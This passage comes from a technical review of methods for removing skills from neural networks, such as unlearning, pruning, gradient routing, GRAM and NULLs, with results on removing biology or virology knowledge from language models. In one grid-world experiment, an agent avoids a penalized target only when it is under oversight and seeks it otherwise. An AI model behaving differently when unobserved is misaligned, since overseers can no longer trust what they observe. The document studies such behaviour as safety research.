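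The researchers then tried to keep the first group's combined task and remove the second's. They deleted neurons, starting with those that affected the first task least, and retrained the network on that task for 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery had to come from parts that had survived. They deleted as many neurons as they could while still restoring the first task to 98% accuracy. At that point, they could often recover some of the second task.

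The outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. In some networks the same procedure removed the second task robustly. A developer who tests removal on one network therefore can't assume it will work on another with the same design and training data.

More training could separate the tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on the first task alone, with a penalty called the group lasso. For each neuron g, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared weights, then adds the results:

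$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} w_i^2}$$

This pushes whole neurons toward zero instead of individual weights. After the extra training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the first task, but they could not recover the second task no matter how many they deleted.

The choice of training data probably mattered as much as the penalty. When a network trains on every skill at once, the group lasso could favour packing two skills into the same neuron. Two neurons with one weight of 1 each have a total penalty of 2, while a single neuron with both weights has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Here the prediction loss covered only the retained task, so it did nothing to preserve the other. Unlike BIMT, this method needs labelled data, because someone has to decide which examples to keep.

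The results for a real language model were less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to specialize it in Python code. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream dimensions, choosing either the ones that seemed least important for Python or random ones, and then retrained the model. The model pruned by importance did better at first, but after 5,365 steps both versions had a loss of about 1.30, the same as the original model.

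This suggests that the model has no clear set of "Python neurons", but the importance scores were only estimates, and better ones might have revealed more structure. The scores correlated fairly well with the actual effect of removal for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for residual stream dimensions (0.05). The researchers also didn't measure what the pruned models lost outside Python, so the experiment can't show whether pruning removed other skills.

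### What entanglement adds to the cost

Researchers call two bodies of knowledge entangled when a network represents them with shared structure. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that every unlearning algorithm in its tests did worse when the model's representations of the data to forget and the data to retain were more entangled.

Erasing one concept from an image generator can also damage related ones. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that erasing "horse" made pictures of donkeys and zebras visibly worse. With an erasure method called STEREO, the score for preserving other concepts fell steadily as measured entanglement rose, from 31.96 for "castle" (entanglement 0.27) to 1.81 for "dog" (0.89).

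In comparisons like these, the data or the concept changes along with the entanglement, so some other property of the harder cases could explain the damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changed the model. They trained six language models, with 254 million parameters each, on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text. The share of training that used labels to steer biology into a small part of the network varied across the models from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points.

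To check that this worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged each text's activations in the last layer and measured how far the biology texts were from the others. By all three of their measures, the models were more disentangled when more of the training used labels, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting, a 0.4 increase in the loss on biology.

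| Unlearning method | What it does | Reduction in collateral damage, most disentangled models against the most entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology and lowers it on other subjects | about 4 times |
| RMU | Corrupts the internal representation of biology | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other subjects while moving the weights away from their original values | about 1.3 times |

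The direction is the same in all three rows, but the evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence regularization, the differences are small and the error ranges overlap. RMU did very little damage to other subjects in any of the models, and the model with 20% labelled training did about as well as the most disentangled ones. Medicine, chemistry and other neighbouring subjects were damaged more than distant ones, partly because the unlearning methods received no examples from these neighbouring subjects to protect.

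Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their change in training may have altered properties of the models other than entanglement. The fourfold reduction applies to unlearning by retraining, since they did not delete the part of the network that held biology. The result supports separating skills before removing one, but they achieved the separation with labels, and the study gives no reason to expect the same from a length penalty.

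### Repairing the damage

The developer may be able to repair collateral damage by briefly retraining the ablated network on retain data. Whether the target skill stays removed depends on why it shared a unit with the other skills.

In the example with three features and two neurons, repair works well. After the developer deletes the first neuron, the network detects f₂ and f₃ at three-quarters of their former strength, and multiplying both readings by 4/3 restores them to full strength. The remaining neuron has zero activation when f₁ is present, so it carries no information about that feature, and training on the retain data does not reward relearning it.

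In the task with three squares, a successful repair restores the feature that the developer wanted to remove. If the developer deletes the x₁² unit to remove y₁ and then retrains on the retain data for y₂ and y₃, those outputs can recover only if the network learns to compute x₁² again. The network then has what it needs for y₁ except a connection to the output.

Simple fine-tuning of an unlearned model can also inadvertently reintroduce erased concepts, as Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) note in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. In the parity experiments, the procedure included retraining to restore the retained task, and it often left the unwanted task partly recoverable. If the developer runs the relearning test right after the cut and repairs the network later, the test may miss a skill that the repair makes easy to recover.

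Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, try to limit the damage during removal with a two-phase method. The first phase raises the loss on the forget data while preserving accuracy on loosely related retain data. The second repairs the damage to closely related retain data, adjusting the direction of each update so that it doesn't undo the forgetting. They report better retention and more faithful removal than earlier methods. This constraint can stop the repair from directly restoring the target output, but any feature that a retained skill also needs must remain somewhere in the network.

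## Gradient routing: using labels to decide where a skill is stored

Gradient routing happens during training, whereas unlearning and repair both start from a trained network in which skills may already share neurons. The developer reserves part of the network for the target skill and uses labels to direct learning from the forget data into it. After training, the developer can delete that part without searching for it.

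### How a mask steers learning

Each training step has two halves. The forward pass computes the network's output, and the backward pass works out how the loss would change with each weight. Cloud and colleagues leave the forward pass as it is and alter the backward pass with one line of code, which replaces a layer's activations with

$$\text{mask}\cdot\text{act} + (1-\text{mask})\cdot\operatorname{stopgrad}(\text{act})$$

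The stop-gradient function returns the activation unchanged, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. The two terms add up to the original activation for any mask, so the mask doesn't change the output. It only multiplies the gradient that passes back through the activation. A mask of 1 leaves that gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it and 0.5 halves it. Each example's label determines which mask applies.

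Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons, the second of which the developer has reserved for the target skill:

$$h_1 = w_1x, \qquad h_2 = w_2x, \qquad y = a_1h_1 + a_2h_2$$

If x and all four weights equal 1, the output y is 2. Suppose the correct answer is 3, the loss is half the squared error, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from each weight. On a forget example, the mask is 0 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, so w₁ stays at 1 and w₂ rises to 1.1. On a retain example, no gradients are masked, as in Cloud and colleagues' language models, so every weight rises to 1.1. The last two rows of the table show selective gradient masking, a later variant.

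| Method and label | w₁ | a₁ | w₂ (reserved) | a₂ (reserved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, forget | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gradient routing, retain | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Selective gradient masking, forget | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Selective gradient masking, retain | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the original method, the forget example changes a₁, a weight that belongs to the ordinary neuron, because a₁ comes after the mask. The retain example also trains the reserved neuron, so retained skills may come to depend on a part that the developer intends to delete.

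Masks can also keep two kinds of data apart. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on handwritten digits. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of a 32-number code and 5 to 9 to the other half, with an L1 penalty on the code. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, an autoencoder trained on one set of digits produced a code that also worked well for the other set, which it had never seen.

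### Expand, route, ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called expand, route, ablate. They expand the model by adding neurons to certain layers. While training it from scratch, they route selected tokens (words or pieces of words) in the forget data to the new neurons by lowering the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. After training, they ablate the model by deleting the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune it on retain data to repair the damage.

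In 2024 they tested this on the 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. Forest stories made up 20% of the data. To imitate imperfect labelling, the researchers hid the labels on some of them and treated those stories as retain data. They compared the method with data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled forget data and so still trains on every forest story with a hidden label. Whenever labels were missing, expand, route, ablate raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after retraining.

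With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method. Once the researchers corrected for general damage to the model, expand, route, ablate was only as robust as RMU, though combining the two worked better than either alone. The loss on other stories rose in proportion to the amount of data they routed, so finding more of the forget data improved the removal but made the model worse at other stories.

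They also tried a model with 700 million parameters. They picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text, then retrained it for 20 steps on two documents from a biology forget set. The table gives the loss at each stage.

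| Text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The ablation alone fails the retention test because it hurt performance on general text more than on virology. But 32 steps are too few to relearn much about the world, so most of the general damage was probably spoofing rather than lost information. After the repair and retraining, a selective effect remains. An increase of 0.182 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability, as a geometric average, compared with 3% for an increase of 0.032. The effect extends beyond the 20 tokens, but it is small, and most of the initial rise on virology disappeared after very little training.

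Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the choice of data to route, the region to reserve and the mask values. Routing single tokens also ignores context. For example, their list of tokens to route included "cell", which can mean a prison cell as well as the kind a virus infects.

### Absorption, and why DEMix failed

The experiments with hidden labels worked because of absorption, the tendency of a region trained on labelled examples to take up related learning from unlabelled ones. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, labelled forest stories create features in the reserved neurons that are useful for forest stories in general. Those neurons are therefore also active on unlabelled forest stories and help predict them. This leaves less error to drive the same learning in the other neurons.

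Suppose a correct prediction needs a signal of 1 and the reserved neurons already supply 0.9. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the missing signal, so the other neurons receive a tenth of the gradient they would receive if the reserved neurons were absent.

DEMix is an older design in which each layer has separate blocks of neurons, called experts, for different kinds of data, and only one expert takes part in each forward pass. An unlabelled forest story goes through the retain expert, which has to learn about forests because the forget expert is not active. At every level of labelling below 100%, deleting the forget expert lowered the loss on forest stories instead of raising it. The retain expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories, and predicted forest stories better.

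In another test, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream and found that Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also became associated with that dimension. This is weaker evidence, because words with related meanings tend to have similar representations in any language model. The researchers also report absorption in a reinforcement learning agent with two kinds of target.

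### Masking the weights

Shilov and colleagues introduced selective gradient masking in December 2025. It masks the gradients of weights instead of activations. On a forget example, the backward pass runs normally, but the training code discards the updates to all unreserved weights. This closes the leak through a₁. On an example with a retain label, the code sets the reserved weights to zero during the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. In the example above, y is then 1 instead of 2, and the larger error moves w₁ and a₁ to 1.2. Unlabelled examples train the whole network as usual.

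To test it, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons for Spanish, and they hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories. They measured leakage as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model must be trained on to match the ablated model, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the ablated model was trained on. With a fifth of the labels hidden, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after ablation it was no better at Spanish than an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage was therefore 0.7%, compared with filtering, where leakage is always 100%.

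Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish should be easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology, because Spanish contains many tokens that English lacks.

To examine absorption directly in the same network, the researchers turned off all the masks and measured the size of the updates that each language would cause. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights, as the theory predicts, but the ordinary weights received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not test this.

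For a more realistic task, they removed biology from their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. They compared the result with a weak filter, which leaves out articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also leaves out medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less training compute, and a negative penalty means it would need more.

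| Method | Biology (to be removed) | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. It was the only method that hurt performance on general subjects, by 5% in this calculation and 6% elsewhere in the paper. The filters improved it because they replaced the missing articles with more text on other topics. The original form of gradient routing was much less efficient in this test, and ended with losses like those the weak filter reached after only a fifth of its training. A second experiment, which removed articles on the military and warfare, gave similar results.

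In the relearning test, the model needed about 92 million biology tokens to relearn biology, seven times the 13 million needed after RMU. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in its original training data. Relearning took almost as long with the weak filter, 325 steps compared with the model's 350.

A model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly, which would make selective gradient masking look more effective than it is. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models that they had stopped early, at about the same loss on general subjects as the masked model. The masked model still needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. But its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge may have been suppressed rather than removed.

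### When the reserved part is too small

A developer who wants to give virologists the full model needs the reserved part to have learned the skill well. The Wikipedia model, with one attention head and 64 of the 4,096 neurons per layer reserved for biology, didn't achieve this. It had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before the ablation, so most of what looks like removal was a failure to learn the subject.

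Shilov and colleagues then reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update some of the shared weights, including the embeddings, which represent the input tokens. The penalty on biology fell to 30% before the ablation and was 88% after it. This makes the intact model far more useful to a virologist, but it leaves more biology in the public version than filtering would. Since they changed the module's size and the masks together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

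### One block for each restricted subject

Some developers will want to remove several subjects independently. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which add a small block of neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. The ordinary neurons, called the core, are always active. The output of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

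where E₁ is the core, the other E's are the added blocks, and each m is 1 if its block is active and 0 if not. Deleting virology means setting its m to zero for good and discarding the block.

When GRAM trains on a batch of virology text, the forward pass uses both the core and the virology block. The block always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it with a set probability. On general text, the core always learns, and a randomly chosen block is sometimes active too, so that the core works with or without the blocks. Unlike the original gradient routing, GRAM changes the forward pass, because it switches off the blocks for other subjects.

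Results for GRAM are in compute ratios. The ratio compares two points on the learning curve of an ordinary model trained on all the data:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{steps the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss}}{\text{steps the ordinary model needs to reach its own final loss}}$$

Suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 3.2 after 60,000 steps and finishes 100,000 steps with a loss of 3.0. A model with a loss of 3.2 then has a ratio of 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 on everything retained and 0 on everything removed. But even a model that never saw a removed subject has a ratio well above 0 on it, because of its general knowledge of language. The fair target is therefore the ratio that filtering achieves.

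Roland and colleagues began with a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and treated four topics, such as alien encounters, as restricted. They compared GRAM with filtering and four other methods. Two of these train a model on general text, then fine-tune it for each topic, either as a complete copy or through LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the frozen original model. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, retrains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on forget data. The last column gives the ratio on removed topics after brief retraining.

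| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM is within about 0.02 of filtering in every column. LoRA has lower ratios on removed topics but is also worse at general stories, which probably accounts for part of the difference. MaxEnt fails the relearning test almost completely. DEMix does badly even with complete labels, because it has no shared core and each expert has to learn basic English from its own share of the stories.

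The next model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each of these four subjects had its own block, a tenth as wide as the core. GRAM and LoRA again performed about as well as filtering, but filtering needed five times the training compute to produce five versions of the model. Retraining on about half a million tokens per subject mostly reversed MaxEnt's effect.

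GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were active at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four blocks switched on, while LoRA generally got worse when the researchers added adapters together. Because GRAM's four blocks work in any combination, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

The difference was larger when the researchers hid half the labels in a test on a 400-million-parameter model. GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which treated all unlabelled text as general. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, against 0.99 for the other two. Absorption would explain GRAM's advantage, because every block was active on the unlabelled text, but Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

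### Larger models and sensitive settings

Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with filtering and LoRA in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between retained and removed subjects widened with model size for all three methods. They suspect that a small model trained on virology mostly learns English, which it could also learn from general text, while a large model learns more that is specific to virology. Resistance to retraining also increased, but the original training data grew with model size while the retraining sample did not, so the larger models faced a relatively weaker attack. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

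At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the retained subject. The researchers attribute this to a change in how the code adds up gradients. To save memory, the code processes a large batch in several parts and sums their gradients before each update. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had mixed into the blocks' updates and diluted what they learned about their own subjects. Fixing this in a 200-million-parameter model raised the ratio on retained virology from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged.

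The probability that restricted text also updates the core is another sensitive setting. The story model has the following compute ratios at the two extremes of this probability.

| Chance of updating the core | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

No value is best on every measure. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3 to 0.5, which lets some restricted knowledge into the core. The test with half the labels needed different settings, with blocks only an eighth of their usual relative size. A developer training a very large model can't practically try many combinations and would have to reuse settings from smaller models.

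Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM in a production model, and they warn that building it into one would take considerable engineering. They measured losses, which may not fully reflect what a model can do. They also don't know how well the separation holds up under later training stages such as instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. If those stages train the core on conversations about virology, the core could learn some of what the block was meant to hold.

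### Separating millions of sources

GRAM needs a block for every restricted subject, which would be impractical for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this problem with a design called NULLs. Each layer has a backbone of neurons that are always active and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, activates its own random selection of sink neurons, and a mask switches the others off during the forward pass. The backbone has no gradient mask, so every article can update it.

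The separation comes from interference. Every article changes the backbone, so training on other articles keeps disrupting a fact that appears in only one. That article's sink neurons are interrupted far less often, so they learn the fact sooner. The error then shrinks, and training does little to preserve the fact in the backbone. Facts that many articles repeat accumulate in the backbone.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons, and each article used 100 of the sink neurons. They gave the model fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the probability of the right answer with the average for plausible wrong ones. When they replaced an article's sink neurons with those of the most similar article, the model lost the facts unique to the original article but kept the facts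 it shared with other articles. A model retrained without the article behaved similarly. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged shared facts about as quickly as unique ones.

The number of sink neurons per source determines how much the model can store. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, the right answer was on average about as likely as the wrong ones with 50 sink neurons per article, but nearly six times as likely with 250. Using 250 didn't make the facts harder to remove.

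In a separate test, the seven Harry Potter books counted as one source. With that source's sink neurons inactive, the model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. After unlearning with a standard method, retraining restored the knowledge within 10 steps.

These experiments switch the sink neurons off but leave their weights in the file. The source's name determines its mask, so anyone who has the weights and the code could switch the neurons on again. To prevent this, a developer who publishes the model would have to set the sink neurons' weights to zero. NULLs allows this, but different sources share sink neurons. Deleting one article's 100 sink neurons, out of 8,000, also removes an average of 1.25% of every other article's. After about 55 such deletions, each remaining article would have lost half of its sink neurons.

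NULLs is also a poor fit for removing a whole subject unless the developer defined that subject as a source before training. If each article is its own source, the backbone would keep whatever the virology articles have in common, even after the developer deleted all of their sink neurons. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

### Knowledge the model can work out again

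Some facts that appeared in only one article survived in NULLs after the researchers disabled that article's sink neurons. The model retrained without the article could also answer questions about them, so the answers must have followed from other articles. Ghosal and colleagues call these inferred facts and count keeping them as a success, because the aim is to match a model that never saw the source. For a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge, keeping them is a failure, because deleting the source does not stop the model from inferring the answer from what remains.

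Filtering has the same weakness. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model trained without any text on biological weapons might still learn enough general biology to help build them, while a model trained without any biology would be useless to biologists. They argue that routing could in principle find a better compromise, because absorption may draw related knowledge into the reserved part without the developer labeling it. But routing doesn't avoid entanglement when a harmful task and a harmless one need the same knowledge.

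A user can also paste the missing dangerous information into the prompt and ask the model to reason from it. Shilov and colleagues expect their ablated models, like filtered ones, to remain vulnerable to this attack, so they recommend using removal alongside other safeguards.

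## The two routes compared

Researchers have used both routes on agents that move around a small grid toward one of two targets. Soligo and colleagues used a length penalty and no labels, and their agent's network split by axis of movement. Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing with labels on some episodes, and their agent's network split by goal.

### An agent divided by goal

Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to go to Diamond and avoid Ghost, two squares placed at random on a 5 × 5 grid. An episode ended when the agent reached either square, or after 32 steps. At the start of each episode, each square independently came under oversight with probability p. If the agent reached a square without oversight, the training code received only the information that it had reached one of the two, not which one.

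The agent's inputs include which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave well only there. When the researchers penalized visits to Ghost under oversight and rewarded every other arrival, the agent avoided Ghost under oversight but went to a nearby Ghost otherwise. No reward can rule this out, because a reward can't depend on information the training code lacks.

The routed agent has two separate small networks, or experts, and a third network called a gate, which sets their relative weight Γ between 0 and 1:

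$$h = \Gamma\,E_{\text{Diamond}} + (1-\Gamma)\,E_{\text{Ghost}}$$

Reaching either square earns a reward of 1. If the square is under oversight, only the matching expert learns from the episode, and the gate learns to select that expert. All other episodes train the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set Γ to 1, which removes the Ghost expert's contribution.

At 1% oversight, where about one arrival in a hundred is labelled, the agent with only its Diamond expert active still performed better than agents trained with the penalty on observed visits to Ghost and agents trained on labelled episodes alone. At 5% oversight, it did about as well as those agents did with six times as much oversight. Below 40% oversight, training on labelled episodes alone never produced an agent that reliably took the shortest path to Diamond, however long the training lasted.

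The researchers also tried an idealized filter, which has access to every outcome but keeps only a random share of the episodes. At 10% oversight, the agent trained with this filter needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent, but its final return was about 0.2 higher. The routed agent almost never headed for Ghost alone, but it walked onto Ghost when that square lay on the shortest path to Diamond. Its training had rewarded arrival at either square, which gave it no incentive to learn a detour.

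The experts' specialization depended on labels. When the researchers kept the gate but removed gradient routing, the experts did not reliably specialize. When they kept routing but fixed the gate at one half, some specialization appeared early in training and then faded on average.

### Why the length penalty divides by axis

In Soligo and colleagues' key task, the inputs give each key's position relative to the agent and identify the target key. Let x₁ and x₂ be the horizontal positions of the two keys, and let s be 1 if the first key is the target and 0 if the second is. With σ as the ReLU and M larger than any position, two hidden neurons are enough to score a move to the right:

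$$\text{right} = \sigma\big(x_1 - M(1-s)\big) + \sigma\big(x_2 - Ms\big)$$

The M terms turn off the neuron for the non-target key. The other three moves work the same way, so the network needs eight hidden neurons, one for each combination of key and move. Apart from s, each neuron links one position to one move.

Suppose the developer arranges these eight links in two clusters. If the clusters follow the axes, no link crosses between them, because horizontal positions affect only left and right, and vertical positions only up and down. If the clusters follow the keys, every move needs one link from each key. One of those two links must cross wherever the move's output is placed, so four of the eight links cross. Dividing by axis gives shorter wiring and therefore a lower penalty.

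Four neurons in this network serve only the second key, two in each axis cluster. Deleting those four would leave an agent that can fetch the first key but not the second, while deleting either cluster would damage both skills. An unlabelled module reflects the most efficient division of the computation, which may not match the skill the developer wants to remove.

### How far the two agents can be compared

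The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that labels alone changed the boundary. Cloud and colleagues divided the network into two experts before training, and the labels only determined which goal each expert served. Soligo and colleagues started with an undivided network. The routed agent trained for 328 million environment steps, and the other agent trained for 6 million frames.

The inputs differ too. Soligo and colleagues supplied horizontal and vertical positions separately, so dividing the network by axis incurs little length penalty. Cloud and colleagues encoded the grid cell by cell, and a target in a corner cell affects both horizontal and vertical moves. A length penalty might therefore divide the Diamond and Ghost agent in some other way.

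The skills also differ in kind. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as detecting a target and working out the path to it, from a disposition, which determines which available path the agent takes. Moving along an axis is a capability, while preferring Ghost to Diamond is closer to a disposition. An agent without its Ghost expert can still navigate, so a little training with rewards for reaching Ghost might restore the old behaviour. Cloud and colleagues warn that even ordinary training after the cut could change a disposition, which limits how far a developer can repair the agent. Their language-model experiments are better evidence than this agent about removing dangerous knowledge such as virology.

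### Boundaries, labels and costs

The table compares the routes more broadly, including later forms of gradient routing.

| | Length penalty | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the boundary | Nobody in advance; it emerges in training | The developer, before training |
| Labels needed for training | None | Labels on at least some forget data |
| Labels needed after training | Enough to identify the module | Only enough to test the removal |
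| Skills nobody foresaw | Removable if they happen to have their own module | Usually require a new training run |
| Cost to retained skills before or after the cut | Average return 0.8% to 12.5% lower in the grid agents, before any cut | Compute penalty of about 5% on general subjects in the Wikipedia model, after the cut |
| Models tested | Small networks | Language models of up to 5 billion parameters |
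| Extra training time | 17% in the grid agents | Very little for the masks |

The figures for retained skills come from different measures and different tasks, so they don't show which method is better. The difference in model size matters more, because only gradient routing has been tested on a large language model.

Masks add little computation because each one multiplies an activation once. Cloud and colleagues' largest model had a width of 1,536, so passing a single activation through a square weight matrix takes 1,536 multiplications. Masking it adds one more, an increase of less than 0.1%. The training code needs only one mask per category of data, not one per example.

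Most of the effort in routing goes into obtaining labels and finding good settings. If the developer later adds a skill to the list, the model may need to be retrained from scratch. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, notes that fine-tuning leaves less room to influence a model's structure. It suggests directing new learning into an added module, but this would not move what the model already knows into that module.

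### Skills nobody foresaw

The best argument for the unlabelled route is that nobody can list every dangerous skill in advance. Suppose a developer discovers after training that a model is good at a kind of fraud that nobody had thought to label. A routed model has no part reserved for that skill. Absorption may have drawn some of it into an existing reserved part, but only if the skill is closely related to the labelled data. A network trained with a length penalty might already have a suitable module.

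The developer still needs examples of fraud to find the module. With 20 modules, 500 forget examples and 500 retain examples, disabling each module in turn would take 20,000 runs of the network, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to retrain a large model. The length penalty therefore lets the developer label examples later and label fewer of them.

Examples also help a developer find relevant neurons in an ordinary network. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compares a model trained with a spatial loss to a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained without one. In both models, the researchers used test inputs to find neurons that responded selectively to faces, scenes, language and other categories. These neurons formed large patches in the spatial model and were scattered in the other. The spatial model's advantage was smaller for language,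 general problem-solving and reasoning about other people's thoughts than for sights and sounds. No neurons passed the stricter statistical threshold for reasoning about other people's thoughts, so the researchers relaxed it. The skills developers might want to remove from a language model seem closer to these abstract abilities than to recognizing faces.

A developer can delete scattered neurons as easily as neighbouring ones, so grouping a skill's neurons together does not in itself make the skill easier to remove. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested neurons selected for four domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no spatial training. In all four domains, disabling the domain's own neurons reduced accuracy more than disabling neurons selected for other domains. This held whether the researchers replaced activations with zero, with their average,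 or with values from a contrasting input. A length penalty is therefore worth adding only if it lets developers remove a skill with less damage to other skills than this kind of selection causes in an ordinary model.

Longer training might also separate skills without labels. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studies grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. The paper reports that unlearning was 40–90% more effective after grokking, and that the correlation between the updates for forget data and retain data fell from about 1 to about 0.45. It attributes this to distinct functional modules and calls the updates approximately orthogonal. But at a correlation of 0.45 the updates still overlap considerably, so a step that raises the loss on forget data would tend to raise it on retain data too.

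### Recovery after removal

A deleted skill can return in a different part of the network. Lo and colleagues pruned half of DistilBERT's neurons and recovered most of its performance after two passes through the training data. After adjusting for the number of neurons left in each layer, they found that the last layer's share of place-name neurons fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%.

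Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to similar words. Before the pruning, one neuron in layer 5 responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, it also responded to "Damascus" and "Venezuelan". This is a problem for any method that deletes a cluster, because related neurons outside the cluster may help the network relearn the skill faster.

Lo and colleagues also included a random control in DistilGPT2, a small model, and the result complicates their account. Pruning the half of the neurons that ranked highest for place names reduced the F1 score for names of all kinds from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning a random half reduced it from 0.443 to 0.219. In this model, the top-ranked neurons evidently mattered less than average. Because the targeted pruning had done little damage, the model's rapid return to 0.454 afterward is weak evidence of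 relearning.

Later work on pruning for efficiency found similar resilience. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from language models specialized in mathematics or code, and fine-tuning restored much of the lost performance. The earlier *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of an image classifier, and a single pass of retraining brought accuracy back to within one percentage point of the original. These models were not trained to keep skills apart, so a network with well-separated modules might recover more slowly.

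A result from a network with a built-in module suggests that cutting out a module can remove a skill. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) adds a pathway modelled on the cerebellum to a recurrent network. The researchers disabled the pathway and retrained only the output weights. Performance on a memory task partly recovered, while performance on a parity task mostly stayed close to chance. Retraining the whole network would be a harder test, but this experiment rules out the possibility that the cut merely disconnected a working skill from the output.

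### Compensation without retraining

Some networks compensate for an ablation immediately. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer in a language model was disabled, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and so encourages backups.

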